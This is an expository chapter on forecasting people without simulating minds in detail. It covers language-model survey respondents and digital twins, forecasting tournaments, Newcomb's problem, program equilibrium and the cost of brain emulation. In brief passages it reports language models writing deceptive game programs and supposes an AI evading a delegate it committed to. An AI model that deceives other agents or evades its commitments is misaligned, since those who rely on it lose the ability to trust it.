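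Jansson concludes that coarse-grained predictions are usually the best we can hope for in complex social systems, because each extra variable in a model needs data to support it. One exception is online media, where companies can track every click and use records of past behaviour to predict in detail what users will do, without simulating their minds.

### Language models as survey respondents

Large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous amounts of human writing, are a much richer substitute for people. A researcher can give the model a description of somebody and ask it to answer questions as that person would.

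In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues tested this approach on 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers gave a language model varying amounts of this information and asked it to predict answers they had withheld. They have since revised the study using Claude Opus 5.5, a model from 2026. The table shows the results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used American survey of attitudes.

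| Method | Information about the person | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Sample's most common answer | None | 59.3% |
| Language model | Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Language model | Interview | 69.4% |
| Language model | Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Decision trees | Demographic facts and survey answers | 72.6% |
| Smaller language model with extra training | Interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
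| The participants themselves, two weeks later | – | 79.5% |

The decision trees are the most interesting comparison for the bargain. A decision tree sorts people with a series of simple tests, such as whether they attend church every week, and nobody would think it has experiences. The trees still matched the leading language model, though they had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the question they were predicting. The smaller language model in the table had the same advantage, but Claude did not. A language model is therefore more useful when nobody has asked the question before.

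Much of the personal detail was unnecessary. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the full transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy was 68.7%.

A perfect simulation could add more than the remaining gap between 72.8% and 79.5%, because people's own consistency does not strictly limit how well their answers can be predicted. Suppose somebody would answer yes to a question on 80% of days and no on the rest. Two of their answers will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a forecaster who always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. A detailed simulation might do better still if it captured whatever leads the person to answer no on a particular day. That would rarely be very useful, though, because an opinion that changes from day to day is a poor guide to what somebody will do next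 month.

Very crude methods already predict the survey answers of whole groups closely. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a model that runs on a laptop and learns without interviews or individual records. The paper measures error by total variation distance, the share of people who would have to change their answers for the prediction to match the survey. On held-out questions from familiar families of surveys, the model's error was 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% for the national figure. The model helped more with comparisons between groups, where it got the direction of the difference right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the statistical model.

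### Averages and individuals

In this research, a digital twin is a language model given extensive information about a particular person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They then ran 19 new studies in which these people and their twins answered the same questions. The studies involved 1,784 people and covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

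The researchers scored accuracy as one minus the average error divided by the length of the scale. If someone answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. Even poor predictions score fairly high on this measure, and random answers scored 0.629. The language model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, 0.746 with 14 demographic facts and 0.748 with all the available information. The last two scores were statistically indistinguishable, so hundreds of additional answers about each person barely improved accuracy.

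The extra answers did help the twins rank people. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, averaged 0.20 with full information and 0.145 with demographic facts alone. Twins can rank people correctly and still get every answer wrong, as when two people answer 2 and 4 and their twins answer 3 and 5.

Errors about individuals would matter little in a population forecast if they cancelled out, as they do in a life table, but language models' errors often don't. If a thousand twins are each off by one point in the same direction, their average is also off by one point, whereas it would be exactly right if half were too high and half too low. Peng and colleagues found many shared errors. Their twins were more trusting than the people they represented, more accepting of hiring by algorithm and better informed. On average, the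 twins' mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as the average of ten randomly chosen people, so a forecaster who can reach ten members of the population might as well ask them.

Park and colleagues got more encouraging results, probably in part because their test was easier. The General Social Survey includes questions about religion, politics and family, which a long interview about someone's life is likely to cover. The questions in the new studies were often about things the twins' source material barely covered. Park and colleagues also found that combining interviews and surveys removed about half of several common distortions, including biased averages and answers that vary too little from person to person.

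Dahiya takes a different approach with Anacreon, a system of 400 models, each trained on text by a cluster of similar writers. Its typical model scored 0.775 on the accuracy measure that Peng and colleagues used. The two figures are hard to compare because Anacreon predicts a much narrower population, small merchants who take card payments, and because an AI agent extracted the test questions and answers from what people had written. The score therefore doesn't establish how well Anacreon would predict replies to a real questionnaire. The paper also comes from the company that built the system for a customer, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

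### Experiments and unfamiliar situations

Governments and companies often care more about how people would respond to a change than about what they think now. To test whether simulations could predict such responses, Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both the participants and the simulations. One examined how an action's perceived intent affects blame. Across the five experiments, the simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.92, so the simulations were good at telling large effects from small ones. But they exaggerated the effects, typically by a factor of 4.9 even when given the fullest information.

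Five experiments are too few to establish much. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a larger test, in which GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 American survey experiments. They found a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. Accuracy stayed high for studies that were still unpublished and so could not have been in the model's training data.

Whether the exaggeration matters depends on the decision. A health agency that can afford one of three advertising campaigns only needs to know which works best, but an agency deciding whether to run any campaign needs to know the size of the effect. If a campaign only pays for itself when it persuades at least 5% of people, and a simulation predicts 10% when the truth is 2%, the agency will waste its money. A short trial on real people could correct the estimate without simulating any minds.

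Choices in economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger, were harder to predict. On a scale from 0 to 1, the language model's average error was 0.29 with full information, including two hours of conversation about each player's life. This was slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everybody. The players' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so there was room for improvement. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of their values may not reveal how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

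In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur, an existing language model that they had trained further on people's choices instead of their self-descriptions. The training data included more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialized psychological theories did. But when Peng and colleagues based digital twins on Centaur, it did worse than a general-purpose GPT model. They note that the cause may have been Centaur's older underlying model or the unfamiliar format of their questions.

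A related result shows why unfamiliar situations are a hard test. People tend to stick with the default option. Peng and colleagues found that their twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the classic result was in their training data. A civilization trying to predict how its citizens would react to an unprecedented technology would likewise have no earlier results to learn from. This is the strongest case for detailed simulation in the survey evidence, since a faithful copy of the human decision process should stick with defaults whether or not anyone has written about the experiment.

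### The Fragile Families Challenge

In the Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested how well researchers could predict what happens in people's lives. They used a long-running study of American children born around 2000, which had collected nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families from the child's birth to age nine. They withheld part of the data collected at age 15 and invited researchers to predict six outcomes, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. They received valid entries from 160 teams.

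The organizers scored predictions by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Thousands more variables and the most sophisticated methods the teams could find made these entries only slightly better than a simple statistical model that used four variables chosen by an expert.

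A detailed simulation might still succeed, because a scan of a child's brain might contain far more information about future grades than the files, which recorded what families said and did. Having too few families to learn from may also explain some of the difficulty. In a 2024 follow-up study, Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and separated errors that better learning could reduce from errors that would remain with any method using the same data. They concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

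Many of the causes also lie outside the person, and a very detailed model of one child would leave most of them out. A family's eviction may depend on a landlord's finances, a factory closure or an illness that begins years after the last interview. To predict the eviction by simulation, an AI would have to simulate the landlord, the factory's managers and everyone whose decisions might affect them, starting from accurate data about all of them.

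A civilization of digital minds might be able to get those data by copying its citizens' exact states, which no social scientist can do with biological people. It could then run the copies forward together. This would remove much of the uncertainty about the starting conditions, though the forecast would still have to include everything that reached the citizens from outside. Each forecast would also create a second population of persons, which the middle and wide forms of the ban forbid.

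### Forecasting tournaments

AI systems can also forecast events directly. In a forecasting tournament, entrants estimate the probability of events such as a government falling before a certain date, and the organizers score the estimates once the outcomes are known. The AI entrants typically read the news, look up how often similar events have happened and reason from there. They do this without simulating the ministers and voters involved.

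In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute used its ongoing test, ForecastBench, to compare language models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. On a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Always answering 50% would score 0.25 before adjustment. Based on the models' rate of improvement, the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a wide margin of error. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus.

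Superforecasters make some of the best political forecasts available without simulating anyone neuron by neuron. They may imagine how a president will react, but they have only a rough idea of how the president thinks. Their success is evidence that much of what is predictable about politics can be predicted without fine psychological detail.

However, most tournament questions resolve within days or months, and entrants can learn from frequent feedback, so tournament results provide little evidence about forecasts for the next century. The results also don't rule out Yudkowsky's fear that a very capable forecaster would build person-like models internally, even if nobody designed it to.

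### The case for detailed social simulation

In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) makes a broad case for simulating societies of at least tens of thousands of interacting minds, including some of each mind's thinking. Researchers might run many variations of the twenty-first century and count how often nuclear war breaks out. They might look for future technologies that destroy any civilization that invents them. They might also study how values change, for example whether religious or secular values tend to prevail, or under what conditions a society's values become permanently fixed. Saad thinks studying values this way is particularly promising, because researchers can't experiment on the values of whole populations and history offers few examples to compare.

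Saad also gives rough personal probabilities. He thinks it more than 90% likely that people will run at least thousands of large-scale simulations within the next century, barring a catastrophe or strict regulation that halts technological progress. If progress continues, he gives about a 60% chance that large simulations containing conscious minds will become feasible. If they do, he gives about a 60% chance that people will deliberately run them on a large scale and about a 40% chance that people will do so unwittingly. Both could happen, and he gives a 25% chance that neither will. The overall chance that such simulations will run on a large scale is therefore about 45% (0.6 × 0.75). He gives only about a 5% chance of a universally enforced ban once they are feasible.

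Saad argues that we can't count on superintelligent AI to make these simulations obsolete by providing better methods. Superintelligence might arrive after the simulations do, or safety concerns might prevent anyone from building it. It might also be too expensive for everyday research, or excel only in areas without chaotic dynamics. Developers might even need large simulations to test it before releasing it. Saad's most general reason is that even a superintelligence will have limited computing power. It could not predict a society's future from fundamental physics, so it would have to use approximations, and simulations are often good ones.

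That reply is a better argument for simulation in general than for simulating minds in detail. An AI short of computing power has a reason to leave out whatever it doesn't need to answer its question, including most of what happens in a simulated person's head. Saad's definition requires only some cognitive processing in each mind, and he expects most large social simulations to contain no conscious minds. He gives Schelling's segregation model as an example of early work on how values affect societies.

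Estimating the chance of nuclear war by simulation would take many runs. If the true chance of war in a century were 1%, researchers would need around 10,000 runs to estimate it to within about 0.2 percentage points. If each run began with eight billion people simulated in detail, they would create 80 trillion people, and the estimate would still be wrong if the simulation misrepresented how generals respond to false alarms. They could use the same computing power to run a simpler model, with detailed command systems and crude civilians, many more times under different assumptions.

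Studying how values change is a stronger reason to simulate people in detail, because nobody knows in advance which parts of human psychology matter. According to Jansson, American acceptance of gay marriage has risen steadily over 50 years while opinion on abortion has changed little. A model could extrapolate both trends without explaining why they differ. Simulating people who argue with their parents and change their minds might reveal the reason. Researchers would still have to check the explanation against real history, but each century happened only once, and they would already know the outcome when they built the simulation.

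White (2015) argues in *Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization* that a civilization like ours probably needs large, psychologically realistic simulations to survive the threats it creates for itself. He argues that billions of people must coordinate voluntarily to avoid nuclear war or ecological collapse. Simulations could let leaders and citizens compare possible futures, see what each would require of them, and agree on a plan before trying it. The simulated people would need motives like those of real people, because a plan that ignores how people react to injustice will fail.

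If White is right, a ban could lead to extinction, which would end any expansion, so even a small reduction in that risk could justify a great deal of computing. But his argument works only if detailed simulations reduce the risk more than the best coarse models would, and he offers no evidence that they do. He accepts that a simulation needs only the dimensions that bear on the question. His main example, a program called CLARION that the cognitive scientist Ron Sun developed, represents a person with a few mechanisms for habits, explicit reasoning and drives. Sun used it to examine Adam Smith's idea that selfish behaviour can benefit everyone.

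An early attempt to guide politics by simulation gives another reason for caution. The Simulmatics Corporation, founded in 1959, sorted American voters into types, predicted how each type would respond, and claimed credit for John F. Kennedy's victory in 1960. Dahiya, drawing on the historian Jill Lepore, recounts that many of its predictions were common sense and that its attempt to model the 1962 elections for the *New York Times* failed. A more lifelike simulation could be more persuasive without being more accurate, and leaders who trusted it might take risks they would otherwise avoid.

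White follows the roboticist Jun Tani in thinking that consciousness arises when an agent's plans conflict with what it perceives and it has to correct the plans. Tani studies this process in robots with fairly small neural networks. If the theory is correct, even fairly crude social simulations could contain experiences, and the middle form of the ban would rule out those simulations.

The narrow form would still let simulated citizens debate and negotiate. It would most restrict the simulations White has most reason to want, because a realistic simulation of nuclear war would contain enormous suffering. But researchers studying how such wars begin could stop each run when a leader orders the first launch.

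## One agent's exact choice: Newcomb's problem and programs that read each other's code

Errors about individuals can cancel out in a forecast for a whole population, but not when the outcome depends on one agent, such as a rival about to sign a treaty. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about predicting one person's choice. We can use it to calculate how accurate such a prediction has to be before it affects what anyone does.

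### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or take both. Before you came in, a predictor examined you and guessed what you would do. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected you to take both. The predictor has usually been right about other people, and it can't change the contents now.

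Evidential decision theorists judge an act by the results they would expect if they learned they had done it. They take one box because most people who do so find the million in it. Causal decision theorists count only what the act causes. They take both boxes because the choice can't change what is already inside, so taking both gets them $1,000 more whether or not the million is there.

Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice you make. The evidential calculation gives these expected winnings:

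- One box: R × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

If R is 0.9, one box is worth $900,000 and both are worth $101,000. One box is better whenever

R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000

R > 0.5005

A predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is therefore enough. The statistician Radford Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the threshold rises only to 0.55 if the large prize is ten times the small one. In general, R has to exceed 1/2 + (small prize ÷ twice the large prize), so it has to be close to 1 only when the prizes are nearly equal. With $1,010 in the opaque box, the threshold would be about 0.995.

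Causal decision theorists reject this calculation because it uses your choice as evidence about something your choice can't affect. They would take both boxes even if R were 0.9999. So on either theory, improving a statistical predictor from 51% to 99.99% accuracy doesn't change what you should do. Evidential reasoners will leave the $1,000 behind if the predictor is slightly better than chance, while causal reasoners will take it however accurate the predictor is.

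Real people are less consistent. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thinks many would still take one. In a 1992 experiment that Neal discusses, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice with high accuracy. No such program existed and only about a dollar was at stake, but 65% took one box. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), between 42% and 45% of participants gave up a guaranteed reward when researchers told them that an AI had predicted their choice. In other scenarios, people made the equivalent choice 27% of the time when the predictor was an AI, 37% when it was a human expert and 11% when there was no prediction. People's belief in a prediction changed their behaviour, and nobody had to simulate them to produce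 that belief.

### Prediction by category

Neal argues that a predictor could stage Newcomb's problem with present technology, though many philosophers have dismissed the problem as science fiction. The predictor would sort people into categories by ordinary facts, such as whether they have studied philosophy, and find out how often people in each category take one box.

Suppose that 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor always predicts the more common choice in each category, it will correctly predict 73% of the people who take one box and 89% of those who take both. It can make these rates equal by predicting "one box" for a random 14% of the larger category. It will then be right 77% of the time whether a person takes one box or both, which is far above the threshold.

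The predictor could do better with more facts. Twenty yes-or-no facts define more than a million categories, too many to study one by one, but a statistical model that combines the facts only in pairs needs just 231 numbers. Collecting the data would require some deception, because the first people studied would have to believe the predictor was already accurate. Neal considers this only an ordinary practical difficulty.

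People know things about themselves that a coarse predictor doesn't, which is one of its weaknesses. Neal discusses a story in which a philosophy graduate student learns that the predictor asked her only whether she studies philosophy. She knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so before choosing she can work out that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, so even an evidential decision theorist would take both. The predictor can avoid this by keeping its categories secret. A predictor that used a detailed simulation would have less need for secrecy, since the simulation would also include the student's private reasoning.

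Neal thinks you should take both boxes when the predictor works by category. He compares the problem to a version in which the predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Everyone then finds the same amount in the opaque box, so those who take both always get $1,000 more than those who take one. People who take one box still expect to do well, because they treat their own choice as a sign of what the majority does.

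Defenders of taking one box can answer that in the original problem, people who do so leave richer on average. Neal attributes this to whatever common causes, such as upbringing or education, led to both the person's choice and the predictor's guess. He compares it to an imaginary case in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Hardly anyone thinks that people in this situation should give up smoking to avoid cancer.

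### When near-certainty matters

A prediction needs to be nearly certain when a mistake would cost far more than a success would gain. The main example in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) is a game in which Bob's robot offers Alice an investment. If she walks away, both get 0. If she trusts the robot and it cooperates, both get 20. If it cheats her, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. When the robot cooperates with probability p, trusting it pays if

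20 × p > 100 × (1 − p)

so p has to exceed 5/6, or about 83%. If being cheated would cost Alice 200,000, she would need 99.99%. An AI deciding whether to give a rival control of its weapons might face odds like these.

Changing the deal may be easier than improving the prediction. The same paper adds a partial-trust option, in which Alice gains 10 if the robot cooperates and loses 25 if it cheats. She then needs to be only 71% sure that it will cooperate. Businesses use deposits and small first orders for the same reason.

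### Simulating the person who decides

Neal expects predictions based on a person's category to improve as the predictor uses more facts, but he argues that an accuracy of around 0.9999 would require simulating people's thoughts in detail. Someone's choice might depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or on whether their pencil breaks during a calculation, so the predictor would have to simulate the room as well. It also couldn't rely on statistics about other people, because a brain described in detail would differ too much from every other brain on record.

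This argument applies mainly to hard choices. Coarse methods can predict easy ones with near-certainty, such as whether a homeowner would trade their house for a sandwich. Newcomb's problem is hard because thoughtful people disagree about it and may change their minds as they think it through. Neal also has no proof that simulation is the only way to predict such choices. A model trained on millions of brain scans might predict them better than he expects.

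Simulation might not reach 0.9999 either. Quantum physics rules out copying a person's physical state exactly without disturbing the original. An approximate copy would be enough if thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain, but nobody knows whether it does. Neal suspects that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being very similar to the participant, but that for some people this being would often make a different choice. The predictor would then have created a mind and still have an unreliable prediction. It could run several simulations and predict the majority choice, but this would create even more minds.

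If a detailed simulation is conscious, as Neal assumes, it experiences standing in front of two boxes and trying to decide. You then could not tell whether you are the real participant or the simulation. Suppose the chances are equal and you want the real participant to get the money even if you are the simulation.

- If you are real, taking one box loses $1,000.
- If you are simulated, taking one box gains the real participant $1,000,000, because the predictor fills the box on the basis of what you do.

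The expected gain from taking one box is ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000, or $499,500. Causal decision theorists would therefore also take one box. They would still take both if they believed simulations have no experiences, because they would then know they were not simulations.

Here a detailed simulation gives causal reasoners a reason to leave the $1,000 behind, which statistical accuracy alone can't do. But the predictor could get the same result without predicting anything, by promising to pay $1,000,000 afterwards to anyone who takes one box. Simulation has an advantage only where nobody can make or enforce such a promise, as might be true between distant civilizations. It also raises the moral worry called mindcrime in its plainest form, because each prediction creates a person whose existence probably ends once they have chosen.

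AI systems would be much easier to simulate than humans. Neal points out that a predictor could copy the exact state of an AI running on an ordinary digital computer, run the copy on a faster machine in an identical artificial environment, and predict the original's choice perfectly. In a civilization run largely by AI, many of the agents worth predicting would be such AIs. If an AI were sentient, its copy presumably would be too, and the middle form of the ban would forbid running it. But anyone who can copy an AI can also read its code, so they may not need to run the copy.

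### Program equilibrium

Game theorists have studied code-reading mainly through the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each of two players can either give the other $3 (cooperate) or take $1 (defect). Each gets $3 if both cooperate but only $1 if both defect. Whatever the other does, though, each player is $1 better off defecting, so two selfish players will both defect.

Now suppose each player submits a computer program to choose for it, and each program can read the other's code first. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace this idea to a 1988 paper by Howard and credit the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz with developing it in 2004. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself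 and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets $3, but a player who submitted anything else would get at most $1. Even a causal decision theorist has a reason to cooperate here, because the code one player submits affects what the other player's program does.

Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't settle how to divide the gains. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets more than the amount the others could force it down to. For example, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time. They would average $1.80 and $3.40 respectively, and the first player would accept this because the alternative is $1.

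Checking for an exact copy takes almost no computing power and doesn't require simulating anyone. But Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the programs defect against each other. The players therefore have to agree on the exact code beforehand. Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

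### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program would examine what the other program does and ignore how its code is written. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz and colleagues (2014) proposed programs that try to prove mathematically that the opponent will cooperate. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

When FairBot plays against itself, this seems to lead to an endless loop, with each program trying to prove something about what the other can prove. It doesn't, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument, which in outline is as follows:

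1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. FairBot's code tells it to cooperate if it finds a proof of P. So if P is provable, P is true, and this can itself be proved from the code.
3. According to Löb's theorem, any statement for which a logical system can prove "if this is provable, it is true" is one that the system can prove outright.
4. A proof of P therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

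Spacing and comments no longer matter, because they don't affect what the programs do. But the argument also works for a program that defects when it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two such programs would both defect, so designers have to choose the right statement for their programs to try to prove.

FairBot's search for a proof could go on forever, and no real computer has unlimited time. Critch showed that a version of Löb's theorem also holds when programs search only proofs up to a certain length. Two programs can still cooperate if both length limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

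### Cooperation by simulation

A program could instead run its opponent and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and they never finish.

Oesterheld (2018) found a simple remedy in *Robust program equilibrium*. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations that ends when a program cooperates without looking. Every earlier program in the chain copies that choice, so both players always cooperate. Each chain contains an average of 1/ε programs, including the one that starts it, or 20 programs if ε is 0.05.

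A smaller ε gives better protection against defectors but makes the chain longer. In the game above, a program with ε = 0.05 earns an average of 95 cents against an opponent that always defects, because it gives away its dollar one time in 20. With ε = 0.5, it would earn only 50 cents, but the chain would average two programs instead of 20. Cooperating would still be the opponent's best response, as it is for any ε below 2/3. Using the smaller ε therefore adds an average of 18 simulations and saves 45 cents only if the opponent defects.

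Even those simulations may be unnecessary. Oesterheld told Filan that a compiler (software that translates code into a form a machine can run) could analyse the two programs, recognize the pattern and work out the result without running the chain. This is the same kind of shortcut as dividing by 12 to find where a clock's hand will point.

### Games in which players can simulate each other

Simulation can also help when only one player can do it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other before choosing. In the game between Alice and Bob, Alice knows that Bob would profit from sending a robot that cheats. Without simulation, she therefore walks away and both get 0.

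Suppose that she can pay 1 to find out what the robot will do. Both players then randomize in equilibrium, and the payoffs determine how often they do each thing:

- An honest robot always earns Bob 20. A cheating robot earns him 100 if Alice trusts it without looking and 0 if she simulates it first. The two are equally good for him when she simulates 80% of the time.
- By not simulating, Alice saves 1 but risks losing 100. The two options are equally good for her when 1% of the robots cheat.

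Alice gets 18.8 on average and Bob gets 20, both much more than when she couldn't simulate. Bob may therefore want to make his robot easier to understand, or even help pay for the simulation. If simulation became cheaper, he would cheat less often, but Alice would still have to simulate 80% of the time to deter him from cheating.

An 80% chance of being caught is enough to deter Bob, so Alice doesn't need a perfect simulation. A coarse test that detected just over 80% of cheating robots and passed every honest one would deter him just as well, provided she committed to using it every time. If the test also rejected some honest robots, she would lose some good deals.

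If Bob's robot chooses using an unpredictable physical process, Alice can learn only the odds of each choice, even from a perfect simulation. Bob could build a robot that cooperates 84% of the time. Alice would still gain slightly by trusting it, with an average payoff of 0.8 before the cost of the simulation, while Bob would get 32.8. Kovarik and colleagues also found that it is computationally hard, in general, to determine whether allowing simulation would lead to a better outcome for both players.

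Players can also run simulations together. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies a setup in which, with probability p, the players watch simulated versions of themselves play the game before they play it. The simulated players have the same chance of watching a simulation first, and so on. The paper proves that this is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, with probability p of another round each time. In the $1-or-$3 game, cooperation can be stable once p reaches 1/3. When p is 1/3, the players need only one simulated game for every two real ones on average.

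### Proof and simulation compared

| Method | What it needs to know | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The other program's code and enough logic to reason about it | A search for a proof, which may be long | Programs too complicated to prove anything useful about |
| Simulation | How to run the other program, but not how it works | About 1/ε runs when both programs simulate | Choices that depend on unpredictable randomness, and games with several players |

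Several players cause trouble because the simulations multiply. In a three-player game, each program would have to simulate both of the others. With ε = 0.05, it would start 1.9 new simulations on average, each of those would start an average of 1.9 more, and the computation would probably never end.

Proving something about an agent's program doesn't require running it, so this method would suit a civilization that accepted a ban on detailed simulations of minds. But such proofs may rarely be possible. Oesterheld likes the approach but questions how many real programs anyone could prove things about, and a large neural network would be especially hard. Filan regards the results about proof as a model of agents that have good reasons, though not necessarily strict proofs, for their beliefs about each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes simulation as the more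 practical method.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, showed that a program that relies on proof will cooperate with one that relies on simulation. The simulating program either cooperates without simulating its opponent or copies its opponent's simulated move, so the other program can prove that if it cooperates, the simulating program will too. An agent that refused to simulate minds could therefore still cooperate with one that was willing to.

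Language models can judge a program less formally, by reading its code and estimating what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well leading models could predict and classify programs' strategies, and had the models write programs to play against each other. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative and others were deceptive. Because a model only estimates what a program will do, a program written to mislead it might succeed.

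Most of the programs in this research are very short, and nobody would think they have experiences. A sentient AI could publish the code of one such program and let it decide on the AI's behalf. Other agents could then read or simulate the program without simulating the AI's mind. Similarly, Oesterheld points out that governments can read each other's laws and constitutions, which partly determine how those governments will act.

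A delegate is useful only if other agents can check that the AI will carry out the delegate's decisions. This is fairly easy for a single payment, which the AI could put under the delegate's control in advance. It is much harder for a promise about how the AI will behave over the next thousand years, because the AI might find a way around the delegate. Other agents might then want to examine the AI's whole mind. That mind is probably too complicated for them to prove how it will behave, so they would have a stronger reason to simulate it here than in the other cases.

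## Brains: when the mind itself is what is studied

The strongest case for detailed mind simulations is research into how minds work. In most of the cases so far, how a mind works matters only if it helps someone predict what the mind will do. Scientists who study pain, depression or consciousness want to understand the mind itself, and a coarse-grained model might leave out what they are studying.

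### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation is the simulation of a particular brain, built from a scan of its structure. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe how scientists might do it:

1. They preserve the brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, and image each slice finely enough to see the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other.
2. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and works out which neurons connect. Neuroscientists call the resulting wiring diagram a connectome.
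3. A program applies rules for how each part responds to its neighbours and runs all the parts together, along with a simulated body and surroundings.

According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the builders of a brain emulation would need little more than an inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules that the parts follow. They would not need to know how the whole brain produces thoughts, so the emulation could work without anyone learning why it works.

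Researchers in this field reserve the word "emulation" for programs that reproduce a brain's internal steps as well as its outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if someone asked it about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent a memory, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or report that it couldn't.

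An emulation doesn't have to copy every atom if details below some level make no lasting difference to how the brain behaves. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Programmers rely on it when they follow a computer's 0s and 1s and ignore the electric currents underneath. Turbulent fluids have no such level, and if brains don't either, whole brain emulation is impossible. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision, so small details do sometimes matter in brains. But brains also work despite a lot of random noise, and a model with errors smaller than that noise would behave as the original brain might have.

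### What one simulated mind would cost

The table shows some of Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for running one human brain in real time.

| Level of detail | What the program tracks | Calculations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | Average activity of 100 million groups | 10^15 | 50 |
| Spiking neurons | When each neuron fires and the state of each connection | 10^18 | 8,000 |
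| Electrical activity | Voltages and currents in small compartments of each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Chemistry | Also the amounts of about 100 substances in each compartment | 10^25 | 1 million |
| Proteins | Also the amounts, states and locations of proteins | 10^30 | 1 billion |
| Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

The chemistry row is based on dividing the brain into 10^16 compartments and tracking 100 substances in each, which makes 10^18 quantities. Updating a quantity takes about 1,000 calculations, and the program updates each one 10,000 times a second, so the total is about 10^25 calculations per second.

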